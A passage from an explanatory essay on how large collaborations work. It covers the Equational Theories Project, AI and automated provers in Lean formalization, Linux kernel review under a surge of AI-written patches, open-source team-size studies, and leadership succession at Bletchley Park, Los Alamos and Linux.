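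Some of the difficulty came from false implications that have no finite counterexample, which a computer could never refute by searching finite tables. The law x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) implies x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x in every finite magma, but not in every infinite one. One counterexample uses the integers and defines x ◇ y as 2x minus half of y, with the half rounded down. This obeys the first law but not the second, because when x is 1, the right-hand side of the second law is 0.

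Perhaps two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest was to show that

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), law E1729,

does not imply

x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)), law E817.

Contributors spent several months building a suitable magma and proving in Lean that it worked. They combined techniques that others had developed for easier cases, such as enlarging a small magma and filling in an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time under rules that prevent contradictions. Several people wrote the finished proof, which has just over 4,000 lines of its own. Different people could work on different hard cases, and several could help formalize a known construction in Lean, but nobody could list the lemmas a construction would need before it existed.

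Contributors also tried to settle every implication with only finite magmas considered. They settled all but whether law E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, and the mirror image of that question. Tao (2024) opened a discussion of the question in *FINITE* on 5 December.

Two days later Jose Brox posted a proof, found by an automated prover, that the implication holds under an extra assumption about the multiplication table. Tao asked for a version that people could understand. Within an hour Matthew Bolan had posted the main steps, and Tao had found that they needed only a much weaker assumption than Brox's, that for every x, some y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

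If y ◇ x = x, then E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). In a finite magma that obeys E677, every row of the table contains each element exactly once, which allows cancelling the same element from the left of both sides of an equation. Replacing the x on the left with y ◇ x and cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Setting y equal to x in the original E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Comparing the two and cancelling x twice shows that y is (x ◇ x) ◇ x, so y ◇ x = x is E255. A counterexample must therefore be a finite table, obeying E677, in which some element never appears in its own column.

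This exchange looks more like Polymath1 than a queue of claimed tasks, since each person's next step depended on what the previous person had posted. Lean would have checked a finished answer, but they couldn't have used it to decide which partial result was worth pursuing.

The group has since ruled out several kinds of counterexample. Equational Theories' *Equation 677* includes a proof that no finite magma of the form ax + by + c is a counterexample. Contributors have also built many finite magmas that obey E677, often by gluing smaller ones together. By January 2026 they knew of examples in 37 sizes up to 100. Rudi Schneider maintained a search program and a database of examples, but people did not always add what they found. In early February David Renshaw reported that he and George Tsoukalas, with some help from AI, had built several more at a workshop the week before. Bruno Le Floch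 then confirmed that the one with 55 elements matched one he had found earlier but never added to the database.

None of these examples settled the question. It was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

### How much language models contributed

Bolan and colleagues report that automated theorem provers, which use older search methods, were much more effective than language models, although some participants had hoped the models would generate many of the proofs. The models helped write code for the visual tools and complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT also correctly guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law, which settled every implication from that law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already thought of. These findings apply to publicly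 available models up to early 2025.

A small neural network trained on the project's answers predicted whether one law implied another with 99.7 percent accuracy. About 66,000 of its answers were still wrong, and nobody could tell which from the predictions alone.

In 2026 Damek Davis, Tao and the SAIR Foundation ran a competition in which programs had to answer the same kind of question. An entry earned credit only if it supplied a Lean proof of its answer (*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, 2026), so competitors could use any search method, however unreliable. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that tries quick methods first and alternates between looking for proofs and looking for counterexamples. The program solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and came sixth, but it had limited success with infinite counterexamples in further tests.

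Other results point to the same weakness. *The Equational Theories Project* left open whether 96 laws with five operations, none of which has a finite model of more than one element, have an infinite model. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) presents a method that settled 28 new cases of this kind. It also cites the ALPS benchmark, in which programs proved 110 implications but constructed only four models. The strongest AI reasoning system in the benchmark's fixed test constructed no models.

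A machine's proof may also be correct without helping anyone understand why. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026), one prover took 137 steps to prove an implication. The report introduces a program that breaks such proofs into parts, proves each part separately and reassembles them into a shorter proof. Bolan and colleagues think using automated provers so early may have kept them from finding some interesting human proofs. They had developed a sophisticated theory of one law before someone found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. If the counterexamples had come first, the group would not have developed the theory.

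### Machines that write the Lean code

Language models and other AI systems had a larger role in translating known mathematics into Lean in 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in a project that adopted the Equational Theories Project's task system. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says AI did the work in 11 days. He created Lean and is enthusiastic about AI, so his account would be stronger with confirmation from Buzzard's team.

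Axiom Math used many AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom said the team imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found tasks they could do in parallel. But mathematicians had been organizing the Stacks Project since 2005, with each result building on earlier ones, so the agents did not have to divide up the subject from scratch. The team also relied at first on one of its Lean experts to teach the agents good style.

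Axiom doubted that the project would work, partly because the agents' definitions had to be compatible across the whole library. Lean would reject a proof that used a definition incorrectly, but it would accept a consistent definition that did not capture what mathematicians meant.

The same issue arose in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Its Lean proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. De Moura says the proof passed when members of the Lean community checked it with verifiers they had built themselves. Mathematicians are still debating whether the statement it proves answers the original question.

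## Large open-source software projects

In an open-source project, someone who knows the program usually has to read a proposed change before accepting it. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, so programmers seldom have a check as reliable as Lean, which can check a stranger's proof without anyone reading it.

The largest well-documented example is the Linux kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and allocates memory and processor time. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student. According to *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* from It's FOSS, the kernel's source files now contain more than 41 million lines.

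### How a change reaches Torvalds

*How the development process works*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a fix reaches the mainline, the official version of the kernel. A developer who has fixed a wireless driver, the code that lets the kernel operate a wireless card, posts the fix to a mailing list for other people to criticize. The fix is posted as a patch, a file of the lines to add and remove. Once the developer has answered the objections, the maintainer of the wireless code applies the patch to his or her own copy of the kernel. The maintainers of the networking code as a whole then merge the wireless changes into theirs. When Torvalds opens the next merge window, a period of about two weeks, they ask him to pull their collection into the mainline, which only he can do.

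For the next six to ten weeks Torvalds accepts little except fixes and publishes a test version about once a week. Then he releases the new kernel and the cycle starts again. A minor fix can go through quickly, but a large or controversial change may take years.

Two patches that work separately can fail when combined. For example, if one patch adds an input to a function, a new driver written for the old version of that function will not compile. To find such conflicts early, one maintainer regularly combines the pending changes from all the subsystems in a trial version called linux-next. In July 2026 it contained 8,523 changes, and Brown (2026), in *-next status as at v7.2-rc5*, reported "a lot of collisions", which he considered normal for that point in the cycle. Dividing the kernel into subsystems therefore leaves some reciprocal interdependence, but a computer can detect much of it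 by trying to compile the combined code.

The table shows how many people take part. The counts leave out merges, which only move existing changes from one copy of the code to another. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, compiled the figures for the first two releases in *Some 5.14 development statistics* (2021) and *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026). The last row comes from Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*.

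| Release | Date | Changes | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.14 | August 2021 | 14,735 | 1,912 | 261 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

### What the hierarchy saves

The 3,021 developers of version 7.3 form about 4.6 million possible pairs, but few of those pairs need to talk. Someone who writes a wireless driver deals with the wireless maintainer and a few reviewers. The documentation warns newcomers not to try to follow every conversation on the main mailing list, which can carry 500 messages a day.

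The reduction in work is clearest for Torvalds. To judge every change in version 5.14 himself, he would have had to read about 234 a day for nine weeks. Instead, he made 384 merges, about six a day, each bringing in 38 changes on average. In an older release with more than 9,500 patches, he personally selected only 112. He examines some of the rest closely, but he usually trusts the subsystem maintainers, who trust the people below them.

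Far more people share in writing the Linux kernel than in deciding what goes into it. A maintainer who applies someone else's patch adds a sign-off to it. In Corbet's tables for version 6.19, the 20 most active authors wrote about 18 percent of the changes, while the 20 most active maintainers gave about 47 percent of the sign-offs on other people's patches. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, signed off on 991 patches in 70 days, or about 14 a day. Sign-offs don't measure how carefully a maintainer read each patch. Maintainers also share the reviewing with others, and about 56 percent of the patches named at least one reviewer.

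The hierarchy is also quite flat. A patch rarely passes through more than two or three maintainers' copies, and Corbet found in *Some 5.1 development statistics* (2019) that a lot of code still went directly from one maintainer to Torvalds.

Many contributors don't stay long. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, and found that 36 percent never contributed to a second release. The time spent training a newcomer, which is one of the reasons for Brooks's law, often benefits only one release. But an accepted patch, like one of Hora's stable units, remains useful after its author leaves.

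### Apache and Mozilla

The Linux figures combine new features and repairs, but *Two case studies of open source software development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2002) separates them for Apache, a program that sends web pages to browsers. The study uses Apache's change history and database of problem reports. Nearly 400 people had contributed code, but the 15 most active had written 88 percent of the added lines.

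The top 15 core developers made about 83 percent of all changes to the code but only 66 percent of those that fixed a reported problem. Reporting problems was the most widely shared work. Some 3,060 people submitted 3,975 reports, and the 15 most active reporters accounted for only about 5 percent of them.

Only 591 of those reports led to a change in the program, so somebody had to deal with nearly seven reports for each useful one. Some useless reports are inevitable when people can report a problem without understanding the program, but sorting them takes up the time of people who understand it.

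The second case was Mozilla, a browser that began as a commercial product. Netscape published its code in 1998 and continued to pay many of the developers. Mozilla was much larger than Apache, and a single module had two or three dozen main contributors. Each module had an owner who had to approve changes. Mockus and colleagues suggested that a core of up to about 15 people can coordinate informally, while a larger one needs a mechanism such as code ownership. Two projects are too few to establish where that limit lies, especially since one relied on volunteers and the other on a company's employees.

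### Why faults are easier to share out than design

Anyone using a program when it fails can report the fault. Thousands of users have different computers, files and habits, so together they try more combinations than a team of testers could. They don't need to coordinate, and a developer who can reproduce the failure doesn't need to trust the person who reported it. Designing a new feature requires more agreement. If two people choose different ways to store the same information, someone has to reconcile the two designs before either person can finish.

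The programmer Eric Raymond put the optimistic view in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", by which he meant that the solution to each bug would be obvious to someone. He argued that people looking for faults mostly need to talk to a coordinating developer, and seldom to one another. A hundred of them therefore need about a hundred lines of communication, instead of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair. Raymond did not claim the same for design. He thought it would be very hard for a crowd to start a project, and that it needed a working program to test and improve.

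Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption software OpenSSL, is a hard case for Raymond's claim. A new feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. The code did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and get them back with nearly 64,000 more characters from the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Hundreds of thousands of web servers were running the code and anyone could read it, but nobody reported the fault until the spring of 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently within weeks of each other.

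Heartbleed caused no visible failure, so ordinary users had nothing to report. To find it, someone had to read the code or test it with false lengths, and few people did. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time. Defenders of Raymond's claim can answer, probably correctly, that too few people were looking at the code. But if every long-hidden fault counts as proof of that, no fault could refute the claim. The number of users better predicts how quickly people will find faults that inconvenience them than how quickly they will find silent ones.

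Recent figures for two popular browsers support this. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that developers fixed 423 security faults in one Firefox release in April 2026 and 1,072 in Chrome in June, as AI tools made searching for them much easier. Both browsers have paid security staff, and their code is largely public.

### Conway's law and Mozilla's redesign

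Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organizations produce designs that copy the way their members communicate. He reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so the connections between the parts follow the connections between the people. In his example, an organization assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

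Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared pairs of programs that do the same job, such as two word processors. In each pair, one program was developed by a company's close-knit staff and the other by a looser open-source group. They traced the dependencies between source files and calculated the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. In every pair the share was higher for the company's program, in some cases several times higher. One possible reason is that people who rarely meet need to keep their code more separate.

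The comparison has a weakness, however. A volunteer project with badly tangled code may never attract enough contributors to grow. Researchers who choose successful open-source programs would then find mostly well-separated code, even if how the contributors were organized did not influence the design.

In Mozilla's case, the influence ran the other way. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), the same researchers found that when Netscape published Mozilla's code, a change to one file could affect, on average, about 17 percent of the program, compared with about 5 percent for a version of Linux of similar size. A small team then redesigned Mozilla to make it easier for outsiders to work on, and by the end of 1998 the figure was below 3 percent. In a program of 1,000 files, a contributor changing one file would have had to consider about 170 files before the redesign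 and fewer than 30 after it.

Mozilla's code had come from a company, so its first structure fits Conway's law. But the developers restructured it to change who could contribute, so an organization doesn't have to accept the design it starts with. A small team did the redesign. It is hard to tell how many contributors the new structure attracted, because Mozilla also improved its documentation and tools in those years.

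### Do larger teams produce more per person?

Two research groups at ETH Zurich came to opposite conclusions about how the size of an open-source team affects its output. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the number of developers. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) found that output per developer fell as teams grew. The second title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who observed that each person contributes less as a group gets larger.

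| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, most with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 contributors |
| Team size | People who made a change within five days | People who made a change within 295 days |
| Output | Number of changes | Amount of text edited |
| Result | Doubling the team typically multiplied output by 2.5 | Output per person fell |

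The first group typically found that output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, though the exponent varied from slightly below 1 to about 3. The exponent was smaller for large groups of developers than for small ones.

Both groups later suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) repeated both analyses and concluded that the choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. How each group measured team size and output mattered more, and pushed their results in opposite directions.

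Measuring over a short window can make output seem to grow faster than the team even when the team hasn't grown. A team of 20 developers might average half a change each in a quiet week and two each in the week before a release. If the changes are spread among them at random, about 8 people will make at least one in the quiet week and about 17 in the busy one. The number of active people roughly doubles while the number of changes quadruples, from 10 to 40, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8. Yet the same 20 people were there throughout, and nobody made anyone else more productive. The daily counts from the Polymath projects have a similar problem.

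Counting everyone who contributes over a long window can make a team look less productive than it is. If ten people do all the regular work and 40 others each send one small patch over several months, the measured team size rises from 10 to 50. Output per person falls by nearly 80 percent, though the regular developers work as fast as before and the project has gained 40 patches. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in their reply *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that it is difficult even to define a team in such a project. Its members range from a core that may write 90 percent of the code to people who contribute once or only report problems.

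Scholtes and colleagues found further evidence that coordination reduces output per person as teams grow. They linked two developers whenever one edited files that the other had worked on. Output per person fell faster in projects where these links multiplied faster as the team grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats the density of such links as a rough measure of how much coordination a project needs. It is rough because two people can edit the same file without talking, or talk at length before either edits anything.

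Other work suggests how both groups could be partly right. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports that researchers who studied GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors also found that output grew faster than team size. Another analysis found higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest, which is roughly how Apache worked.

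None of these researchers assigned people to projects at random, so a manager can't learn from their results what one more developer would add. Counting changes or characters also gives a careless patch as much credit as a good one of the same length, and leaves out the time someone else spends reading it.

### Maintainers as the bottleneck

That reading time became much harder to ignore once AI tools could write patches and find faults with little effort. In 2025 LWN reported that no flood of AI-written patches had yet reached the kernel's memory-management code. By the following year Lorenzo Stoakes, one of that code's main reviewers, estimated that half or more of what he saw was low-quality AI submissions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that he gave up many of his reviewing duties. A month earlier he had warned about "1,000 slop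 submissions that 2 or 3 people have to do something with".

The networking maintainers had the same trouble with patches that were good enough to accept. For version 7.3 they merged 648 into their development collection, and Kicinski estimated that a third to a half were low-priority fixes and cleanups produced with AI. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* quotes him as writing that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". Late in the cycle they postponed more than 50 fixes to the next version, and Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* reports that their pull request to Torvalds was still large.

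AI also weakened one of the advantages of having many people look for faults. Raymond's argument works best if different people notice different things. In 2026 Torvalds complained that the kernel's security mailing list had become unmanageable, with "enormous duplication" because many people were finding the same faults with the same tools (Kundu, *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*). Someone has to read each duplicate to find out that it adds nothing.

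Some projects responded by restricting what people could submit. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5 percent of that year's security reports described a genuine vulnerability, and about a fifth looked like worthless AI output. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, so the team spent at least about 30 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports to discourage poor ones.

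The drawing program tldraw, whose source code is public, went further that month and began automatically closing all code submissions from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it had become the easy part. Linux stayed open to AI-written patches, but Torvalds said he would be stricter about trivial fixes late in the release cycle, because even those have a small chance of causing new faults. Kernel developers also tried to reduce the code that could attract reports. Andrew Lunn proposed removing 27,600 lines of drivers for network cards that mostly dated from the last century. Phoronix's *Linux May Drop Old Network Drivers* quotes his explanation that newcomers with AI tools were finding faults in drivers that probably had no users.

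Maintainers have started to use AI for reviewing too. An automated reviewer called Sashiko reads patches on many of the Linux kernel's mailing lists and finds real faults. But Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, says that on difficult code it also invents faults, for example by citing a hardware detail that doesn't exist. These false reports are plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them, and Tabba considers a false report worse than a missed fault.

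Yet the maintainers got more work through. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 19,671 commits, including merges, in the window that closed around 1 November 2026, up from 12,468 for version 7.0. Torvalds attributed most of the surge to AI tools, though he noted that people often rewrite the patches the tools suggest. The 58 percent increase shows that the maintainers had not reached a fixed limit. It is weaker evidence of how much the kernel improved, since many of the additions were minor fixes.

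The maintainer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, reported soon afterwards that he was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI-written bug reports. A good fix saves the maintainer work, because he only has to check it rather than solve the problem himself. Torvalds took this as a sign that the situation might be improving, but thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

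## Whether the few central people were necessary

A project can depend on having a maintainer without depending on any particular one. Histories of large projects usually give a lot of credit to a few central people. Those people may have held the project together, so that it would have failed or taken much longer without them. Or the project may have needed someone in each central post, but several people could have done the job, and historians credited whoever did. A successful project looks the same in both cases, so projects whose central people left provide better evidence.

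| Who left | Post | When | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alastair Denniston | Head of Bletchley Park | February 1942 | Edward Travis |
| Alan Turing | Head of Hut 8 | November 1942 | Hugh Alexander |
| Gordon Welchman | Head of Hut 6 | Autumn 1943 | Stuart Milner-Barry |
| Seth Neddermeyer | Leader of the implosion experiments | June 1944 | George Kistiakowsky |
| Edward Teller | Leader of implosion theory | Mid-1944 | Rudolf Peierls |
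| Linus Torvalds | Maintainer of the Linux mainline | September–October 2018 | Greg Kroah-Hartman |

### Handovers at Bletchley Park and Los Alamos

Denniston had run the codebreaking agency since 1919. Early in 1942 the head of MI6, who oversaw it, split it in two. Denniston moved to London with the diplomatic and commercial work, and his deputy, Travis, took over the military work at Bletchley. A few months earlier, the codebreakers Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry had complained to Churchill. Alexander and Milner-Barry later replaced Turing and Welchman.

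Alexander was already handling much of Hut 8's daily management when Turing sailed for the United States in November 1942. The next month, its codebreakers began reading the U-boats' four-wheel Enigma messages again, with the help of a codebook that British sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat. One of Hut 8's greatest successes came just after its founder had left, although the codebreakers still relied on the bombe he had designed. Welchman left Hut 6 to coordinate the development of machines, and Milner-Barry led the hut for most of the period between May 1943 and December 1944, when the number of bombe runs per month more than tripled.

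None of the three departures led to a collapse. But Bletchley was gaining staff and machines throughout, so the growth in output doesn't show whether the successors were better or worse than the people they replaced. Denniston, Turing and Welchman had also made their main contributions before they left, so the fact that work continued without them doesn't show that others could have made those contributions.

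Outsiders could take over management more easily than codebreaking. Smith reports that when academics proved unable to manage, the agency sometimes recruited managers from business. Eric Jones, for example, had been an executive at a textile factory before he became a middle manager at Bletchley. He later directed the agency's post-war successor.

The changes of leadership at Los Alamos are a better test in one respect, because they came while the problem was still unsolved. Neddermeyer began the work on implosion with a small group. As the programme grew, Oppenheimer put Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, in charge and kept Neddermeyer as an adviser. Teller led the group working on the theory of implosion but preferred to think about a hydrogen bomb, so Peierls, a physicist from the British team, took over. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb successfully about a year later.

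Within weeks of these changes, however, the plutonium gun failed and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. The programme gained far more people and equipment, which could explain its progress whoever was in charge. Neddermeyer and Teller also stayed at Los Alamos, so their colleagues could still consult them. The handovers show that someone other than an idea's first advocate can carry it out, but not what would have happened without Neddermeyer in 1943, when almost nobody else thought implosion was the better method.

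### Torvalds's break and the succession plan

On 16 September 2018, Torvalds apologized for years of personal attacks in his emails (Torvalds 2018, *Linux 4.19-rc4 released, an apology, and a maintainership note*). He said he would take time off to change his behaviour and had asked Greg Kroah-Hartman to finish the current version of the kernel. Kroah-Hartman released it on 22 October, after allowing an extra week for fixes, and noted in his announcement that it contained more changes than any of the previous three releases (Greg KH 2018, *Linux 4.19*).

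That figure is weak evidence about the handover, because the merge window had closed before Torvalds left. He wrote that the release had already reached its "calm" period, and Kroah-Hartman returned the job to him just before the next merge window. Kroah-Hartman therefore oversaw only five weeks of mostly small fixes. He was also unusually well prepared, since he already maintained long-term versions of the kernel and had been giving talks on its development process for over a decade.

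Still, the kernel developers took the episode as proof that someone else could do Torvalds's job. Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, cites it in a plan for what to do if the people who maintain the mainline become unable or unwilling to continue. Within 72 hours, the organizer of the latest kernel maintainers' summit, or a backup, must open a discussion with the people invited to that summit. They then meet to consider how to run the mainline, and must announce the next steps within two weeks.

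It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* describes the Linux continuity plan as the first formal succession process in the project's history, and says many people expect Kroah-Hartman to take over. The plan does not name a successor. According to TechSpot's *Linux gets a continuity plan for the day Linus Torvalds steps aside*, Torvalds co-signed the plan but still has the final say on changes to the kernel.

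### Open-source projects that lost their main developers

Linux has far more experienced maintainers than most open-source projects. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. They estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose loss would put the project in serious trouble. Their algorithm estimated each file's main authors from its history, then looked for the smallest group that had written at least half the files. This group was one person in 57 percent of the projects and two people in another 25 percent. The largest group had 26 people.

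The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. By this measure, 315 projects (16 percent) had lost all their core developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived because new core developers took over, and in 86 percent of those cases one new person was enough. Nearly two thirds of the new core developers arrived within a year.

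In about half of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41 percent, all of them were newcomers. Thirty-three of the new developers answered a survey, and their most common reason for taking over was that they used the program themselves. Seven mentioned a lack of time as an obstacle, and five had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Some projects may therefore have stalled even though a capable successor was available.

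The measure has two weaknesses. First, developers sometimes come back, and about 18 percent of the core developers had at some point paused for more than a year between changes. Second, a project could count as a survivor only if someone became a main author of many of its files. If twenty people kept a program working with small repairs to old files, the algorithm would probably count it as lost. Work continued in many of the projects that failed the test, but more slowly, with a median of 126 changes after the loss, compared with 505 in the survivors.

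Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular. They found that about 90 percent had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those had recovered. In 96 percent of the recoveries, a single new developer was responsible.

The gap between 16 and 90 percent probably has as much to do with how each study defined a developer's departure as with the projects' popularity. If a project's only developer finished a small program and nobody changed it again, Avelino and colleagues would not count that developer as gone, because they measured absence against later changes to the project. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted anyone who was inactive for a year. The findings also differ on which projects recover. In the smaller sample, the survivors were younger and had fewer developers than the projects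 that failed, while in the larger one they were older and had more contributors.

Leaders may also leave because a project is already failing, which would make their departure look more harmful than it was. *The dynamics of leadership and success in software development teams* (2024) studied projects written in the programming language Rust and found no evidence that earlier success affected the chance that the lead developer would change. This reduces the concern, at least for Rust.

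### When a leading scientist dies

People rarely choose when to die, so studying deaths avoids much of this problem. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 12,935 elite American life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 41 percent died suddenly.

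The researchers took papers that each scientist had led in the last five years of life, used an algorithm to find other papers on the same subject, and treated each group of related papers as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. They left out the stars' own papers so that the loss of a star's output would not count as a decline in the subfield.

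After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Since coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the total rose by an estimated 5.2 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. Both changes grew over time. The additional papers came mainly from people who had worked in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

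An earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that coauthors published less after a star scientist died, especially if they had worked on subjects similar to the star's. The later study shows that such losses don't have to hold back the subject as a whole, and that the stars may have discouraged outsiders from entering. It found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, and concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Maynard had similarly meant to avoid competing with Polymath8.

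The fall in coauthors' papers in the subfield may overstate how much they lost, since some could have moved to other subjects instead of publishing less. Members of a subfield, unlike those of a single project, can also pursue different questions without fitting their results together, so outsiders can replace a star's papers without having to learn what an integrator knows about a half-finished design. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to fields such as particle physics, where they are enormous.

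### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make the same discovery independently, none of them was essential to it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that such repeated discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 of these discoveries in detail, of which 179 were made by two people, 51 by three, and two by as many as nine. The large projects have examples too. Maynard and Tao found nearly the same sieve at about the same time, and two groups discovered Heartbleed within weeks of each other.

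Merton collected discoveries that several people had made independently, so his cases don't show how often only one person could have made a discovery. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 problems at random and solve it. Many problems will be solved more than once, but each researcher has about a 37 percent chance of solving one that nobody else does. Real researchers tend to choose the same promising problems, which makes duplication more likely, but the example shows that frequent duplication doesn't make everyone replaceable.

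Merton also thought his evidence left room for genius. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, shared with 30 other scientists in total. Although someone else could replace Kelvin on any one of these, it took 30 people to replace him on all of them. A project may therefore still depend heavily on one physicist if it can't recruit 30 more or wait for them to reach the same result.

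There may be more than one good way to organize a project. Discovery is different, because two people who prove the same theorem must arrive at the same statement. Someone else in Welchman's position could have divided Bletchley's work differently and just as well, so a successor doesn't need to have the same ideas as the original leader.

### Small teams, large teams and disruption

Another argument for the importance of a few people comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019). They analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and reported in *Nature* that small teams disrupt science and technology while large teams develop existing ideas. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), also found that small teams produced less-cited work.

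They measured disruption by whether later authors who cited a paper also cited the work it was based on. In the formula

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If a paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, later authors should cite it alone, giving a high score.

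The score also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, two of those ten also cite one of its references, and ten other papers cite only its references. The score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. If the paper had reported the same discovery but listed more background reading, five of the ten might also cite one of its references, and 30 other papers might cite only its references. The score would then be (5 − 5)/40, or zero.

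Larger teams tend to list more references. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) summarizes a related objection by Petersen and colleagues. Over the decades, teams grew while the general increase in citations pushed disruption scores down, so larger teams could appear less disruptive even if team size had no effect. After adjusting for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly with team size.

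Wu, one of the original researchers, replied with two new coauthors in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the positive result, but only when they counted citations over five years or less. Over ten years or more, small teams scored higher again, even after adjusting for the number of references. They argued that small teams' work often takes a decade or longer to attract attention.

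Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, dealt with the references more directly by randomly removing some from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors. In papers published before 1990, disruption then rose with team size for every citation period they tried, from two years to no limit. They also proposed a score that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. This score was better at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognized breakthroughs, and it also rose with team size across about 47 million papers.

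These results leave the small-team claim in doubt for scientific papers, but Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after adjusting statistically for references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes more than the reference count, and their analysis doesn't cover patents or software. Whichever side is right, the number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to how many people did its central thinking, because the main idea may have come from just one of them or depended on discussions with people who aren't listed.

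### Three separate claims

People arguing about leaders often treat three claims as one: that a project needs someone to integrate the work, that only a few people can do it, and that a particular person was irreplaceable.

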